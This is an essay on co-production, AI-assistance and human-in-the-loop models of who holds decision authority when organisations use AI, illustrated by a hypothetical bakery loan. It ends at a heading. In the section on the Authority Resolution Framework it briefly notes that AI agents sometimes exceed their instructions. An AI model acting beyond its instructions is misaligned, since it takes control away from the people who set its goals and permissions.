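# Co-production models of human-AI collaboration and decision authority in organisations

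## Three accounts of how people and AI decide together

Co-production models of human-AI collaboration hold that an organisation's decisions, and the roles and standards behind them, emerge from continuing negotiation among people around an AI system, whose outputs also shape the result. Two simpler accounts compete with them. In the AI-assistance model, AI informs or drafts a decision and a human makes it. In the human-in-the-loop model, a human must review the output of an automated process and can approve, change or stop it. The three accounts disagree about decision authority, meaning who or what has the final say, and this affects whom an organisation should hold responsible when a decision goes wrong.

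### One loan, described three ways

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a bakery asks a bank for €40,000 to buy a second oven. The bank's AI system processes her application and account history, gives her a credit score of 540 out of 1,000, and recommends refusal because the bank's cut-off is 600. A loan officer sees the score and the recommendation. The officer also knows that the bakery's takings fell last year because roadworks closed the street for three months. The officer has the right to approve or refuse the loan.

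Under the AI-assistance model, the score is evidence. The officer considers it alongside the roadworks and decides. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching human control to risk, describes a very similar scenario in which a loan officer or risk manager reviews the AI recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides it. In that scenario, the human also controls when the bank uses the system and can pause it if there are signs of systematic bias.

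In the human-in-the-loop model, the same officer reviews the output of the bank's automated process. The process has prepared a refusal letter, and the officer can release it, change the outcome or stop it. If the officer adds nothing, the system's answer goes out.

"Human in the loop" has several meanings. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied consumer lending in Germany through a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19. They note that computer scientists usually mean a person who helps to train a model, while the European Commission means human intervention in every decision cycle. Their own definition is much broader, covering every human role across a system's life that significantly affects the quality of decisions. It includes much of what co-production researchers study, so it blurs the contrast between human in the loop and co-production. The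 narrower sense, a human checkpoint on an automated process, keeps them distinct.

A co-production description of the loan starts long before the bakery's application. Risk managers and branch heads argued over whether the cut-off should be 600 or 550. Officers learned that accepting a refusal takes one click, while overriding it takes a written justification. In some branches, but not others, they came to treat any score within 60 points of the cut-off as open to discussion. Officers also coached customers on how to fill in the form. The bank's analysts later used the record of overrides to adjust the system. By the time an officer looks at the baker's score of 540, this history has largely determined how officers in that branch interpret it.

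None of this requires software that bargains. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026), a theoretical framework for information systems research, goes quite far in that direction by treating both people and AI as active agents in forming shared practices. People adjust their practices to the AI, and learning systems adjust to people and their organisations. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) give a more careful account in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, and it is enough to describe the loan. They argue that organisational rules can give authority to a machine's outputs without the machine holding authority as a human office-holder does, and that responsibility stays with the people and organisations that run it.

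### Formal authority, real authority and accountability

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their economic model, a better-informed subordinate has real authority when the superior, who holds formal authority, knows too little to overrule them. Accountability is distinct from both. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

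In the loan example, formal authority, real authority and accountability can each lie with a different party. The officer has formal authority because she or he signs. Suppose officers at this bank have four minutes for each application and follow the recommendation in 190 of 200 cases. Then the score may well settle most cases, and real authority lies largely with the scoring system and the people who set its cut-off. The bank is accountable because it has to answer to the baker when she complains.

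The 190 cases do not prove the point about real authority, because an officer who assessed every file from scratch might reach the same answer 190 times if the score is accurate. A better test is whether the officer would have approved the same baker if the screen had shown 640 and nothing else in the file had changed. If so, the score controlled the outcome, but a log of approvals does not show what the officer would have done.

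Real lenders vary a great deal in how much authority they leave to staff. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers receive an AI recommendation, meet online for about half an hour with the applicant and a customer officer, and then make the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. The sample includes only approved loans, so it cannot show how often officers accepted a recommendation to refuse, but the figure suggests that they did not simply follow the AI. The finance workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study that also covers healthcare and management, described the reverse. The system had authority over the consequential decision, and the workers had to explain that decision to customers. They were partly accountable for an outcome they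 had little say in. In the healthcare cases, clinicians still made the final decision and were accountable for it.

Formal authority can also differ from one action to another. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, separates permission to propose, approve, execute and stop, among other actions. A bank could similarly let the officer alone refuse a loan that the system recommends, but require a manager's consent to approve one that it recommends refusing.

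### The points at which a decision takes shape

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring. They argue that when decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations control the resulting conflicts of interest by separating the people who propose and implement decisions from those who ratify and monitor them. With AI, much happens within initiation, so it helps to split that step further.

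| Point | In the loan | Accounts that examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The bank asks whether the baker will repay €40,000, and not whether a smaller loan would suit her | Co-production |
| Choosing data and criteria | Managers select account history as an input and set the cut-off at 600 | Co-production |
| Ranking options | The system produces the score and puts refusal ahead of approval | AI-assistance, co-production |
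| Approving | The officer signs | All three |
| Acting | The bank sends the letter or pays out the money | Human-in-the-loop, co-production |
| Reviewing | Staff examine defaults, complaints and overrides, and revise the system | Co-production; human-in-the-loop only where the reviewer can reopen a case |

Researchers who use the AI-assistance model mostly study how people use advice when they make a choice. Those who use the human-in-the-loop model study human approval and the power to stop what follows. Co-production covers all six points and, more distinctively, the connections between them, such as how a review of last year's overrides changes this year's cut-off.

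Choices made early in a decision process can matter more than the final approval. At the German lenders that Züger and colleagues studied, managers set the rules by which a system turns an applicant's data into a green, yellow or red light. Front-office staff should generally approve green applications and reject red ones, while yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who decides largely independently. Interviewees said that these systems follow fixed rules and use no machine learning, though some front-desk staff called them AI. One adviser described an applicant who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the rating system could not represent it and treated him as having no income. The choice of data had produced a refusal before anyone considered the merits, although staff could overrule the result and sometimes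 processed awkward applications by hand.

In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), company executive Tony Bader argues that by the time a person such as a credit officer approves a decision, the system has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. This is an opinion piece and does not measure the effect.

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, suggests a possible mechanism. Hill separates forming a judgement, which may involve many people and systems, from authorising it, which usually falls to a few. Caveats drop out between the two. An analyst at the bank might write that the score is unreliable for firms with an interrupted trading year, a summary might mention only "some uncertainty", and the officer's screen might show just "refuse". Even if each step were reasonable, the officer would be approving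 something the analyst never quite said. Hill calls this loss of caveats "qualification attrition" and points out that it predates AI, which mainly adds more and faster summaries. The article is conceptual, so how often such losses change a decision still has to be measured.

### What each account predicts

Under the AI-assistance model, the human is expected to remain the decision-maker and to make better decisions. Either expectation can fail without the other. For example, if an AI score is more accurate than an officer's judgment, an officer who copies the score will get better results but will no longer be making the decisions.

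Whether a decision is "better" also depends on what it is compared with. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans as officers set them with the profit that the AI's recommended terms would have earned. Officers did better in 52% of cases, but on average their profit was lower by about 0.5% of the money lent. This comparison measures what people add to an AI, not what an AI adds to people. Officers contributed more when they drew on soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to turn into data, such as the baker's roadworks or whether a borrower's family would help out. They contributed less when they were tired or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

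According to the human-in-the-loop model, a reviewer with the power to override will catch errors. A field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), partly supports this. The lending algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a small set of cases in which human evaluators corrected its mistakes. Frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. When evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation, they did not override much more often, but they chose their cases better. They rejected fewer qualified borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

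So a reviewer needs some way of telling which outputs to doubt, as well as the power to override them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* states the condition more broadly, arguing that approval has substance only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks and really override. Lu's conclusion runs against the co-production model, or at least against using it as a design. Lu argues that the right balance "is not shared authority" and that the algorithm should instead anchor routine decisions, with people intervening under clearly defined protocols.

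The co-production model predicts that the same system will produce different divisions of authority in different settings, and that the division will shift without any formal change. Yasseri and colleagues illustrate the first part with a system that recommends how to allocate work. In one arrangement, staff can question its recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. The same software has much more influence in the second arrangement. Two branches of the bank could differ in this way over the baker's 540.

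*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) describes organisations that drift from human-led to AI-led decisions as the system improves and people challenge it less, while titles, committees and sign-offs stay the same. Both works are conceptual, so they describe what to look for but do not measure how common it is.

The co-production model's prediction may be impossible to disprove, because a researcher could call any division of authority negotiated. It can be tested only against the rival claim that the written procedure and the system's accuracy are enough to predict who controls the outcome. If ten branches with the same software and rules showed the same division of authority for years, that would be strong evidence against the co-production model.

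Organisations sometimes shift decision authority deliberately. The Chinese lender relied on officers alone from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and then brought in new officers with the final say. Management ordered that last change, largely because a cap on interest rates had led the AI to reject too many applicants. The simpler accounts explain a formal reassignment like this well.

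Some of the predictions can be true at once. An officer may catch errors at a checkpoint even while authority is slowly shifting in the same branch. The main conflict is over whether the written procedure shows who decides. The AI-assistance and human-in-the-loop models both assume that it more or less does.

### Analytic, generative and agentic AI

How people and AI decide together depends partly on the kind of system. Analytic AI classifies or predicts from data, as in credit scoring; the Chinese lender's model uses more than 20,000 variables. Generative AI produces new text, images or code, such as a draft memo on the baker's application. Agentic AI plans and takes a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. An agent might request the baker's missing accounts, check them, set an interest rate and pay out the loan.

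In the loan example, analytic AI works mainly at the ranking stage. A generated memo also affects the earlier framing stage, because it determines which facts the officer reads first. An agent can act at every stage, up to and including the final action, and a human may not approve any of it. Hill notes that in such cases executives may have exercised their authority earlier, when they approved the objectives, thresholds and permissions. The agent's mandate then needs attention, because it sets out what the agent may do without asking and the conditions for stopping it and withdrawing permission.

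By late 2026 the best agents can complete long software tasks with little supervision. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as becoming embedded in human workflows, sometimes in groups that divide and coordinate work among themselves. It is harder to say how many organisations let agents make important decisions. The OECD figures that Bader cites show the share of firms using AI rising from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, across countries with available data. Those figures count AI of every kind, so the share of firms using agents in those years can't have been higher, but the figures don't show how much lower it was.

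## How organisation theory explains joint human-AI work

Co-production is a family of theories rather than a single agreed model, and some of the scholars it draws on do not use the term. The scholars agree that neither a system's specification nor an organisation chart is enough to show who decides, because people and technology change each other in use. They disagree about whether an AI system has agency, meaning the capacity to act and affect what happens, and about who or what holds authority once people rely on the system.

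### Two origins of "co-production"

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, uses "co-production" in *States of Knowledge* (2004) for the claim that societies produce knowledge and social order together. How people describe the world depends on their institutions, and those institutions depend in turn on descriptions that people accept. For example, a bank can calculate a credit score only because lenders keep records and the law defines default. Once scores exist, lenders organise their work around them, and some customers take out a credit card they do not need in order to build up a history. The score is therefore partly a fact about the customer and partly a convention. Co-production in this sense does not require people to cooperate, or even to know that they are taking part.

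In *Crossing the Great Divide* (1996), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom defined co-production as a process in which people outside an organisation contribute some of the inputs to a good or service. Police depend on residents to report crimes, for example, and teachers depend on pupils to study. She added that if two inputs are substitutes, the provider should use whichever costs less. Co-production is worthwhile when the inputs are complements, so that more of one makes the other more productive.

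That condition also applies fairly well to AI. An officer who only recalculates what the scoring system has already calculated is an expensive substitute for it, while one who finds out about the roadworks complements it. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that officers at the Chinese lender added more when they drew on soft information. The baker is also a co-producer in Ostrom's sense, since she supplies the accounts and the explanation.

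The two meanings have different implications for authority. In Ostrom's sense, people can contribute to a service without having any say in it. For example, a resident who reports a burglary does not choose which calls the police answer first. In Jasanoff's sense, authority lies with whoever gets others to accept their categories, such as the risk managers who defined a "bad" loan. The co-production model of AI decisions is closer to Jasanoff's, because it deals with how roles and standards form. Neither meaning implies that people and AI are equal partners.

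### Logics, expectations and practices

The model takes its concepts from older research, mostly on organisations without AI. One concept is the institutional logic, a shared set of beliefs and practices that defines which goals and conduct are legitimate. Friedland and Alford, in *Bringing Society Back In* (1991), argued that the major institutions of Western society, including the market, the state and the family, each have their own logic, and that contradictions among these logics give people some freedom in how they act. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury, in *The Institutional Logics Perspective* (2012), developed this into seven ideal types: family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation.

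Several of these logics apply to the bakery loan. Under a market logic, the bank should care about its margin and the cost of handling the file. A professional logic gives weight to an experienced lender's judgment. A state logic favours equal treatment and documented reasons, and a community logic favours keeping a bakery open in the town. An officer who wants to approve the loan can appeal to the professional or community logic, while a manager who wants fewer overrides can appeal to the market logic or to equal treatment.

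Logics also affect who holds power. Thornton and Ocasio (1999) studied American higher education publishers from 1958 to 1990, as the industry moved from an editorial logic to a market logic. In the editorial period, a firm's size and structure helped to explain when its chief executive was replaced. In the market period, competition and the threat of takeover mattered more. The study shows that the grounds on which people gain and lose authority can change with the prevailing logic, although it did not examine AI.

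Expectations are beliefs about what a technology can do and what its users should do. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* that such beliefs help bring about what they describe, because they attract money, staff and attention before anyone knows the results. A promise can also become a requirement. If a vendor tells the bank that its system will cut defaults by a fifth, that figure may go into a budget, then become a target, and eventually give a manager grounds to question an officer who overrides the system too often.

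People's confidence in a technology depends partly on their distance from it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough" in a 1990 study of nuclear missile guidance. Those who built the guidance systems knew their weaknesses, and outsiders opposed to the programme distrusted the systems. Doubt was lowest among people who were committed to the technology but did not build it. In the bank, these would be the managers who bought the scoring system. News coverage also affects confidence. Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that the media are more responsible than academia or industry for how lay observers see AI, partly because journalists so often present progress as a contest between humans and machines.

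The last concept is practice, the recurrent way people do their work. Stephen Barley's 1986 study of two hospitals with identical CT scanners is an early example. In both radiology departments, routine decisions moved from the radiologists towards the technologists who ran the scanner, but the shift went further in one than in the other. Wanda Orlikowski turned this kind of observation into a general "practice lens" in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000). Orlikowski argued that people produce organisational structure by repeatedly using technology in similar ways, and that the structure is not built into the technology itself.

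Her examples include Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. At one consulting firm, the technical staff used it to solve problems together. The consultants, who competed for promotion on individual expertise and had to bill their hours to clients, made little use of the sharing features. One might have predicted this difference from how the firm promoted people, but not from what the software could do.

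Applying the practice lens to AI agents takes some care. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* calls a group of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Agents divide up work and follow recurrent routines that show up in their records, but they are not the social equivalent of a human organisation. A new loan officer learns the branch's habits partly by being embarrassed when she breaks one. An agent's routine can recur without any such social pressure, so a researcher has to look for its source in the instructions, tools and stored context that people gave the agent.

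### How the loop works

In the co-production model, these parts form a loop. Logics shape people's expectations, which shape how they use the system. Over time, that use becomes established practice, which changes whom people defer to and what the organisation next builds the system to do.

At the start of the loop, people who follow different logics expect different things of the same system. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) notes, drawing on a business book, that owners who want efficiency may prefer automation, while managers who could lose their jobs to it prefer augmentation. At the bank, a finance director might expect the score to save labour, while an experienced officer might expect it to provide a second opinion.

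These expectations change the officer's incentives, so her use of the system depends as much on what she believes about her manager as on what she believes about the system. Having to justify an override in writing already makes it more trouble than a refusal. If she also expects to be blamed for an override that ends in default, but not for a refusal that loses a good customer, she has a reason to accept the score even when she doubts it.

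After some months, a way of using the system becomes established practice, as in the branch where scores from 540 to 600 are open to discussion. New recruits learn this band as the way things are done, and may keep to it after everyone has forgotten why it started. The band gives officers some real authority over scores within it but almost none over scores below 540.

In the last part of the loop, practice feeds back into the system. Suppose the branch receives 1,000 applications in a year with scores below 600, of which 300 score 540 or more. Officers approve 60 of those 300 and refuse all of the other 700. If 54 of the 60 borrowers repay, the bank's analysts learn something about how well officers choose within the band, but nothing about the 700, because none of them got a loan. If the analysts then train a tool on past overrides to pick out refusals worth a second look, it will tend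 to pick cases between 540 and 600. The officers' rule of thumb has then become part of the software, which the bank may install in branches that never had the rule.

Deference also changes as colleagues start to consult the officer whose overrides turned out well, or the analyst who can explain the score. If managers conclude from the record that overrides seldom improve results, the market logic gains influence and people begin the next round with different expectations.

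In a 2011 study of engineers who simulated car crashes, Paul Leonardi offered an explanation of when people change a system and when they change how they work. The engineers tended to have the software changed when they saw it as a constraint, and they changed their own routines when they saw it as offering new possibilities. If this holds for AI, officers who find the score obstructive and have access to its developers will probably press for a new version, while those without access may work around it.

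The loop is a hypothesis, and any of its links can fail. Management can order a change in who decides, as the Chinese lender did, without waiting for practice to evolve. The loop does predict, for example, that shortening the override form should increase overrides even if the score's accuracy stays the same. If overrides did not increase, the link from expectations to use would look weak.

### Who sets the rule and who picks the action

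The loop describes how a division of authority changes, while *Humans and Technology* (Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon, 2021) classifies the division at a given moment. The paper uses the term conjoined agency for a shared capacity of humans and technology to act. Within organisational routines, it separates developing the protocol, which means working out the rules for a task, from selecting the action in a particular case. Either people or technology can do each, so there are four forms.

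| Form of technology | Who develops the protocol | Who selects the action | How it could look in the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | The officer compares takings and repayments in a spreadsheet |
| Arresting | People | Technology | Managers write fixed rules, and software refuses or pays out with no way to intervene |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | A trained model works out which account patterns matter, and the officer decides |
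| Automating | Technology | Technology | The model derives the rule and applies it |

The usual example of an arresting technology is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically. People choose the terms, but they cannot easily stop the program in a case they did not foresee.

This classification separates the authority to make the rule from the authority to choose the action, and the officer's signature reflects only the second. In the augmenting form, she chooses the action, but the model has developed the rule that makes the baker look risky. Under the AI-assistance model, she would simply count as the decision-maker. In the arresting form, by contrast, the bank's managers made the rule, but nobody decides the baker's case when it comes up.

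Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon describe newer technologies as exercising "intentionality", which many philosophers would dispute. The classification works without the word, because an observer can tell whose output determines the rule or the action without deciding whether software has intentions. A more practical problem is that a system can belong to two rows at once. The bank's scoring model learnt its weights from data, but managers chose the cut-off, so the protocol comes from both.

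*Competing With Smart Machines* (2025) examines the costs of such arrangements, which it calls the dark side of conjoined agency. It supports the view that AI is more likely to lead to semi-automation than to mass unemployment. If so, many workers will keep their jobs but share them with AI systems on terms that others set, and the augmenting row of the table could describe a loss of authority as easily as a gain in ability.

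### Tasks that move between people and machines

A company can automate a task by handing it to a machine, or augment it by having people work closely with machines on it. Raisch and Krakowski accept that automation and augmentation conflict for a given task at a given moment, but argue that each depends on the other over longer periods and across several tasks. They call this the automation-augmentation paradox. Their argument starts from three popular business books that present the two as alternatives and favour augmentation.

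They argue that a company can automate a simple task, such as processing expense claims, because someone can write down the rules. For most managerial tasks, nobody knows the full rules, so experts have to work with a machine to find them. The experts label examples, check the patterns the machine produces and throw out spurious ones. The IT department cannot do this for them, because much of what experts know is tacit. After many rounds of this augmentation, the model may be good enough to run without the experts, and the task can then be automated.

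Raisch and Krakowski use JP Morgan Chase as one of their examples. Experienced human resources managers at the bank worked with an AI system for a year to find reliable predictors of how job candidates would perform, and to remove predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment, hoping to make it fairer, more consistent and faster. Raisch and Krakowski take the case from a published account and give no measure of whether the assessment improved in these ways.

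The managers in this example exercised most of their authority during the earlier year of joint work. They are no longer present when the system assesses a candidate, but their choices about what counts as a good predictor still affect every result. Raisch and Krakowski also say that people and machines influence each other so closely during such work that it becomes difficult, or even impossible, to separate their contributions to the model. This makes it hard to trace a bad decision to its source, which is a reason to record who approved which criterion while the work is going on.

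Krakowski's later work is more optimistic about augmentation. In the Stockholm School of Economics' *How generative AI is reshaping creativity and decision-making*, a summary of a 2025 article, Krakowski says that many organisations still see AI mostly as a way to cut costs, and that the main challenge is getting them to think about augmentation instead. Krakowski argues that predictive AI improves known solutions, while generative AI helps people explore new ones and can bring different perspectives into a decision. Authority stays with people, who choose how to develop and use the technology.

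This is hard to reconcile with the warning in the 2021 paper that overemphasising augmentation also does harm. The earlier argument seems to apply to much office work that uses generative AI, although exploring ideas with it might be different because that produces fewer stable rules to automate. If officers correct several thousand AI-drafted memos about small firms, their corrections are good material for training a system that needs fewer corrections. An employer that chooses augmentation may therefore be preparing for automation without intending to.

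### Design, use and the meaning of "counterpart"

Researchers have traditionally studied the development of a technology separately from its use. Waardenburg and Huysman (2022), in *From coexistence to co-creation*, argue that this separation does not suit machine learning, because developers and users must work together throughout the life of a system that learns from data. They draw on cases from five organisations and identify data production, explainable AI and deployment as areas where development and use overlap. For instance, an officer who records a reason for overriding the system is both using it and producing data for it.

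On this account, authority lies with the developers and users who take part in that continuing work. In practice, this depends on how closely the two groups can work together. A bank that builds its own scoring model can have its officers work directly with its analysts, but a bank that rents a general-purpose model from a large supplier has little influence over how the model is trained, so co-creation is mostly limited to the instructions, data and permissions the bank adds. Many organisations rent their models this way, so the five cases may show what is possible more than what is usual.

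Close collaboration can also harm the people involved. Waardenburg (2024) describes unexpected consequences for worker safety, based on qualitative research, and argues that researchers should follow the "ripple effects" of supposedly enhanced work through an organisation. A study that measured only whether the AI improved the immediate task would miss these effects.

Anthony, Bechky and Fayard (2023), in *"Collaborating" with AI*, describe three ways of looking at AI. Researchers who treat it as a tool study what users do with it, while those who treat it as a medium study how people interact through it. Anthony, Bechky and Fayard propose a third view of AI as a counterpart within a system of work that includes its design, implementation and use.

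Viewed as a tool, the score of 540 informs the officer, who has the authority. Viewed as a medium, it conveys the risk managers' preferences to her, and her overrides convey her response, so authority depends on whose messages are acted on. Viewed as a counterpart, the scoring system takes part in an arrangement that also includes developers, managers and officers. Authority could lie almost anywhere in that arrangement, and researchers have to find it by observation. Anthony, Bechky and Fayard recommend ethnography, meaning long and close observation of people at work, which researchers have since carried out at an airline, among other places.

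The proposal is to widen what researchers study to include design, implementation and use, so "counterpart" is a slightly unfortunate word, since it suggests a colleague. The drawback is that a study this broad will usually cover only one or a few organisations.

### Whether agency belongs to anyone in particular

Some scholars reject the idea, compatible with all the theories so far, that people and AI are separate things that affect each other. Kuss and Meske (2025), in *From Entity to Relation?*, review research that questions whether agency is a property of separate entities. On the relational view, the loan officer and the score can each refuse a loan only as part of an arrangement that also includes the cut-off, the form and the bank's legal right to lend.

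Susan Scott and Wanda Orlikowski are the best-known advocates of this approach in research on organisations, where it is called sociomateriality. They compared hotel inspections by the British Automobile Association with the rankings on TripAdvisor. Inspectors applied published standards, and hoteliers could talk to them. TripAdvisor's ranking came from guests' reviews and a formula that hoteliers could not see, yet they began to run their hotels with it in mind. The standard for a good hotel came from the reviews and the formula together. In *Exploring AI-in-the-making* (2025), Scott and Orlikowski extend the approach to AI and look for the sources of a system's effects in the history of the practices that produced it. They see authority as belonging to the whole arrangement, though some people plainly have more power to change it than others.

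Leonardi (2025), in *Homo agenticus in the age of agentic AI*, treats people and AI as separate but traces how agency moves between them in what he calls agency loops. A person delegates a task to an AI agent, the agent acts, and the result changes what the person can see and choose next. Suppose an agent gathers the baker's missing accounts and offers her a smaller loan. The loan officer still has the right to decide, but the decision is now whether to withdraw an offer. This sequence of actions has shifted power without changing anyone's job description. In Leonardi's account, authority moves between people and AI, and responsibility has to be traced through the same steps.

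Scholars disagree about whether AI systems are more than tools. *Beyond the tool view of AI*, a 2026 editorial, argues that they produce claims about what is likely, optimal or true, and that these claims, unlike professional expertise, rest on patterns in data. If a professional cannot check such a claim by the methods of her own field, calling the system a tool leaves out the main difficulty. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) instead describes so-called agentic AI as human agency delegated through software, and attributes its apparent goals to the prompts, constraints and evaluation methods that human designers supply.

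Someone could accept both positions, since one is about what users can verify and the other is about who is responsible. The disagreement is about whether a researcher can explain an agent's conduct by examining what its designers intended. Designers of current systems often cannot predict what an agent will do over a long task. This counts against that kind of explanation, but it does not show that the agent is responsible for what it does.

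### The labour behind "collaboration"

By December 2022, Google Scholar had indexed more than 2,250 papers with the phrase "human-AI collaboration". Sarkar objects to this language, arguing that it gives a machine the credit for work that people did. With ordinary software, a programmer builds the program, a user works with it, and each gets credit and payment. AI adds a third group, the data labellers who provide examples of how to do the task, often for very low pay. For example, Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling toxic material for ChatGPT's filters, and many reported lasting harm to their mental health.

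Labelling can also require considerable skill. Sarkar cites interviews with AI developers whose data came from radiologists, farmers and wildlife patrollers, among others. The developers described these workers as "lazy" or "non-compliant" and tried to improve their output through surveillance and penalties. They apparently did not think to discuss the work with these experts. Sarkar concludes that human-AI collaboration is really remote, disguised collaboration between humans, and recommends calling AI a tool.

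Sarkar doubted that AI resembled a human collaborator partly because language models learnt from text alone. That reason is now weaker because many current models also work with images and sound, a change Sarkar expected. The argument about labour does not depend on what the models can do. If anything, a more capable system makes it easier to forget whose judgments went into it.

The recommended remedy is less convincing than the complaint, because Sarkar's description of a tool includes a maker and a user but no labellers. Someone who calls the credit score a tool can overlook labellers as easily as someone who calls it a colleague. The wider forms of co-production do better, at least in principle, because they include design and data production in the system of work. But however relational the theory is, a researcher who observes only the bank's branches will miss a labelling firm in another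 country.

The objection also applies inside the bank. Officers who record reasons for their overrides supply examples for the next version of the system, which is a kind of data work, usually done without extra pay or any say in how the bank uses it. If the bank later automates the task, they will have helped to replace themselves. "Co-production" accurately describes their contribution, but it does not mean that they shared in the authority or the benefits.

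### Whether shared agency dilutes blame

A different objection is that if a decision emerged from a network, everyone in the network can blame someone else when it goes wrong. In the case of the baker's loan, the officer blames the score, the vendor blames the bank's cut-off, and the bank says that an officer made the final decision. *Who Produces?* argues that AI makes this worse because a manager who delegates work to an employee adds another person who can answer for it, while delegating to an AI system adds no one.

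Companies may have an interest in encouraging the confusion. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency is a status that emerges from social interaction and can vary with the observer. They warn that a developer that persuades the public to see its model as an agent could therefore deflect blame from itself onto the model. Their relational theory of agency helped them see that people call things agents, sometimes for their own advantage.

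One reply, from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), is that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility" to it from humans. The paper cites a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold developers responsible. The claim seems right as a point about concepts, since a storm can cause damage without being to blame. It is weaker as a prediction about behaviour, because a survey about fictional robots does not show whom a bank's complaints department will blame, and a company can use the language of agency to avoid an awkward question even if the conceptual point is correct.

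Another reply, in *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), is to look for the people who have control. The paper starts from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to give a command and the probability that others will obey it. In human organisations the two differ because people do not always comply. The paper claims that AI agents have no comparable tendency, and that the gap between formal authority and control arises instead with the people who design and configure them. The first claim is too strong, because agents sometimes exceed their instructions. But someone still chose the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and an investigator can usually find out who.

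The simpler accounts also tend to put the blame on the last human in the process. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users of AI agents can become "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones", people who absorb responsibility for failures that began elsewhere. It identifies four requirements for effective oversight: adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control and timely intervention. The officer with four minutes for each application probably lacks at least two of them. Blaming her for a flaw in the choice of data would be unfair, and it would give the people who chose the data no reason to fix the flaw.

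The objection therefore succeeds against any version of co-production that only describes the network. Describing how a decision came about does not settle who must explain it or compensate the baker, so an organisation needs a separate rule for that. The bank could make its head of risk answerable for the cut-off, the analysts for the choice of data, and the officer for facts she had the time and means to check. Such a rule can be definite even when the causes are mixed, just as a ship's captain answers for a grounding to which the pilot, the chart and the weather all contributed.

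## Models in which a designer assigns the decision

An organisation can try to avoid such disputes by settling in advance who decides. The AI-assistance and human-in-the-loop models both rest on this idea, which comes mainly from engineering and economics. A designer works out what people and machines each do well in a task, then assigns the decision to one or the other. Much of this theory is older than today's AI, and parts of it are much more precise than the theory of co-production.

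### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory at MIT was developing an arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut. The operator recorded a short program to grip the nut, turn it half a turn, pull, and turn again if it was still on the bolt. The computer then ran the program, and the operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

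Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possible divisions of work between person and computer on a scale of ten levels. Their original table ran to three pages, so most later writers use a condensed version, such as the one that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. Applied to the bakery loan, it looks roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does | In the loan |
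|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works from the file alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every loan size and rate the bank allows |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists three loans the baker could probably repay |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends refusal |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | It sends the refusal once the officer clicks |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | It sends the refusal at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops it |
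| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human | It sends the refusal and notifies the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human if asked | It sends the refusal and keeps a log she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human if it decides to | It notifies her only of cases it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the human | It handles the application and no officer hears of it |

The AI-assistance model corresponds to levels 2 to 4, and the human-in-the-loop model to levels 5 and 6. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If an officer is off sick, every refusal waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

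Because a single number is too coarse for most real systems, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and let the designer choose a level for each. The bank's system collects and analyses the data with almost no human involvement but only recommends a decision. Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to judge each chosen level first by its effect on people, including their workload, attention and skills, and then by the system's reliability and the cost of errors.

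The scale describes who does what, but David Kaber of North Carolina State University notes the criticism that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. He also notes the criticism that some of the levels should not be used at all. His paper is the subject of EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

### The work that automation leaves to people

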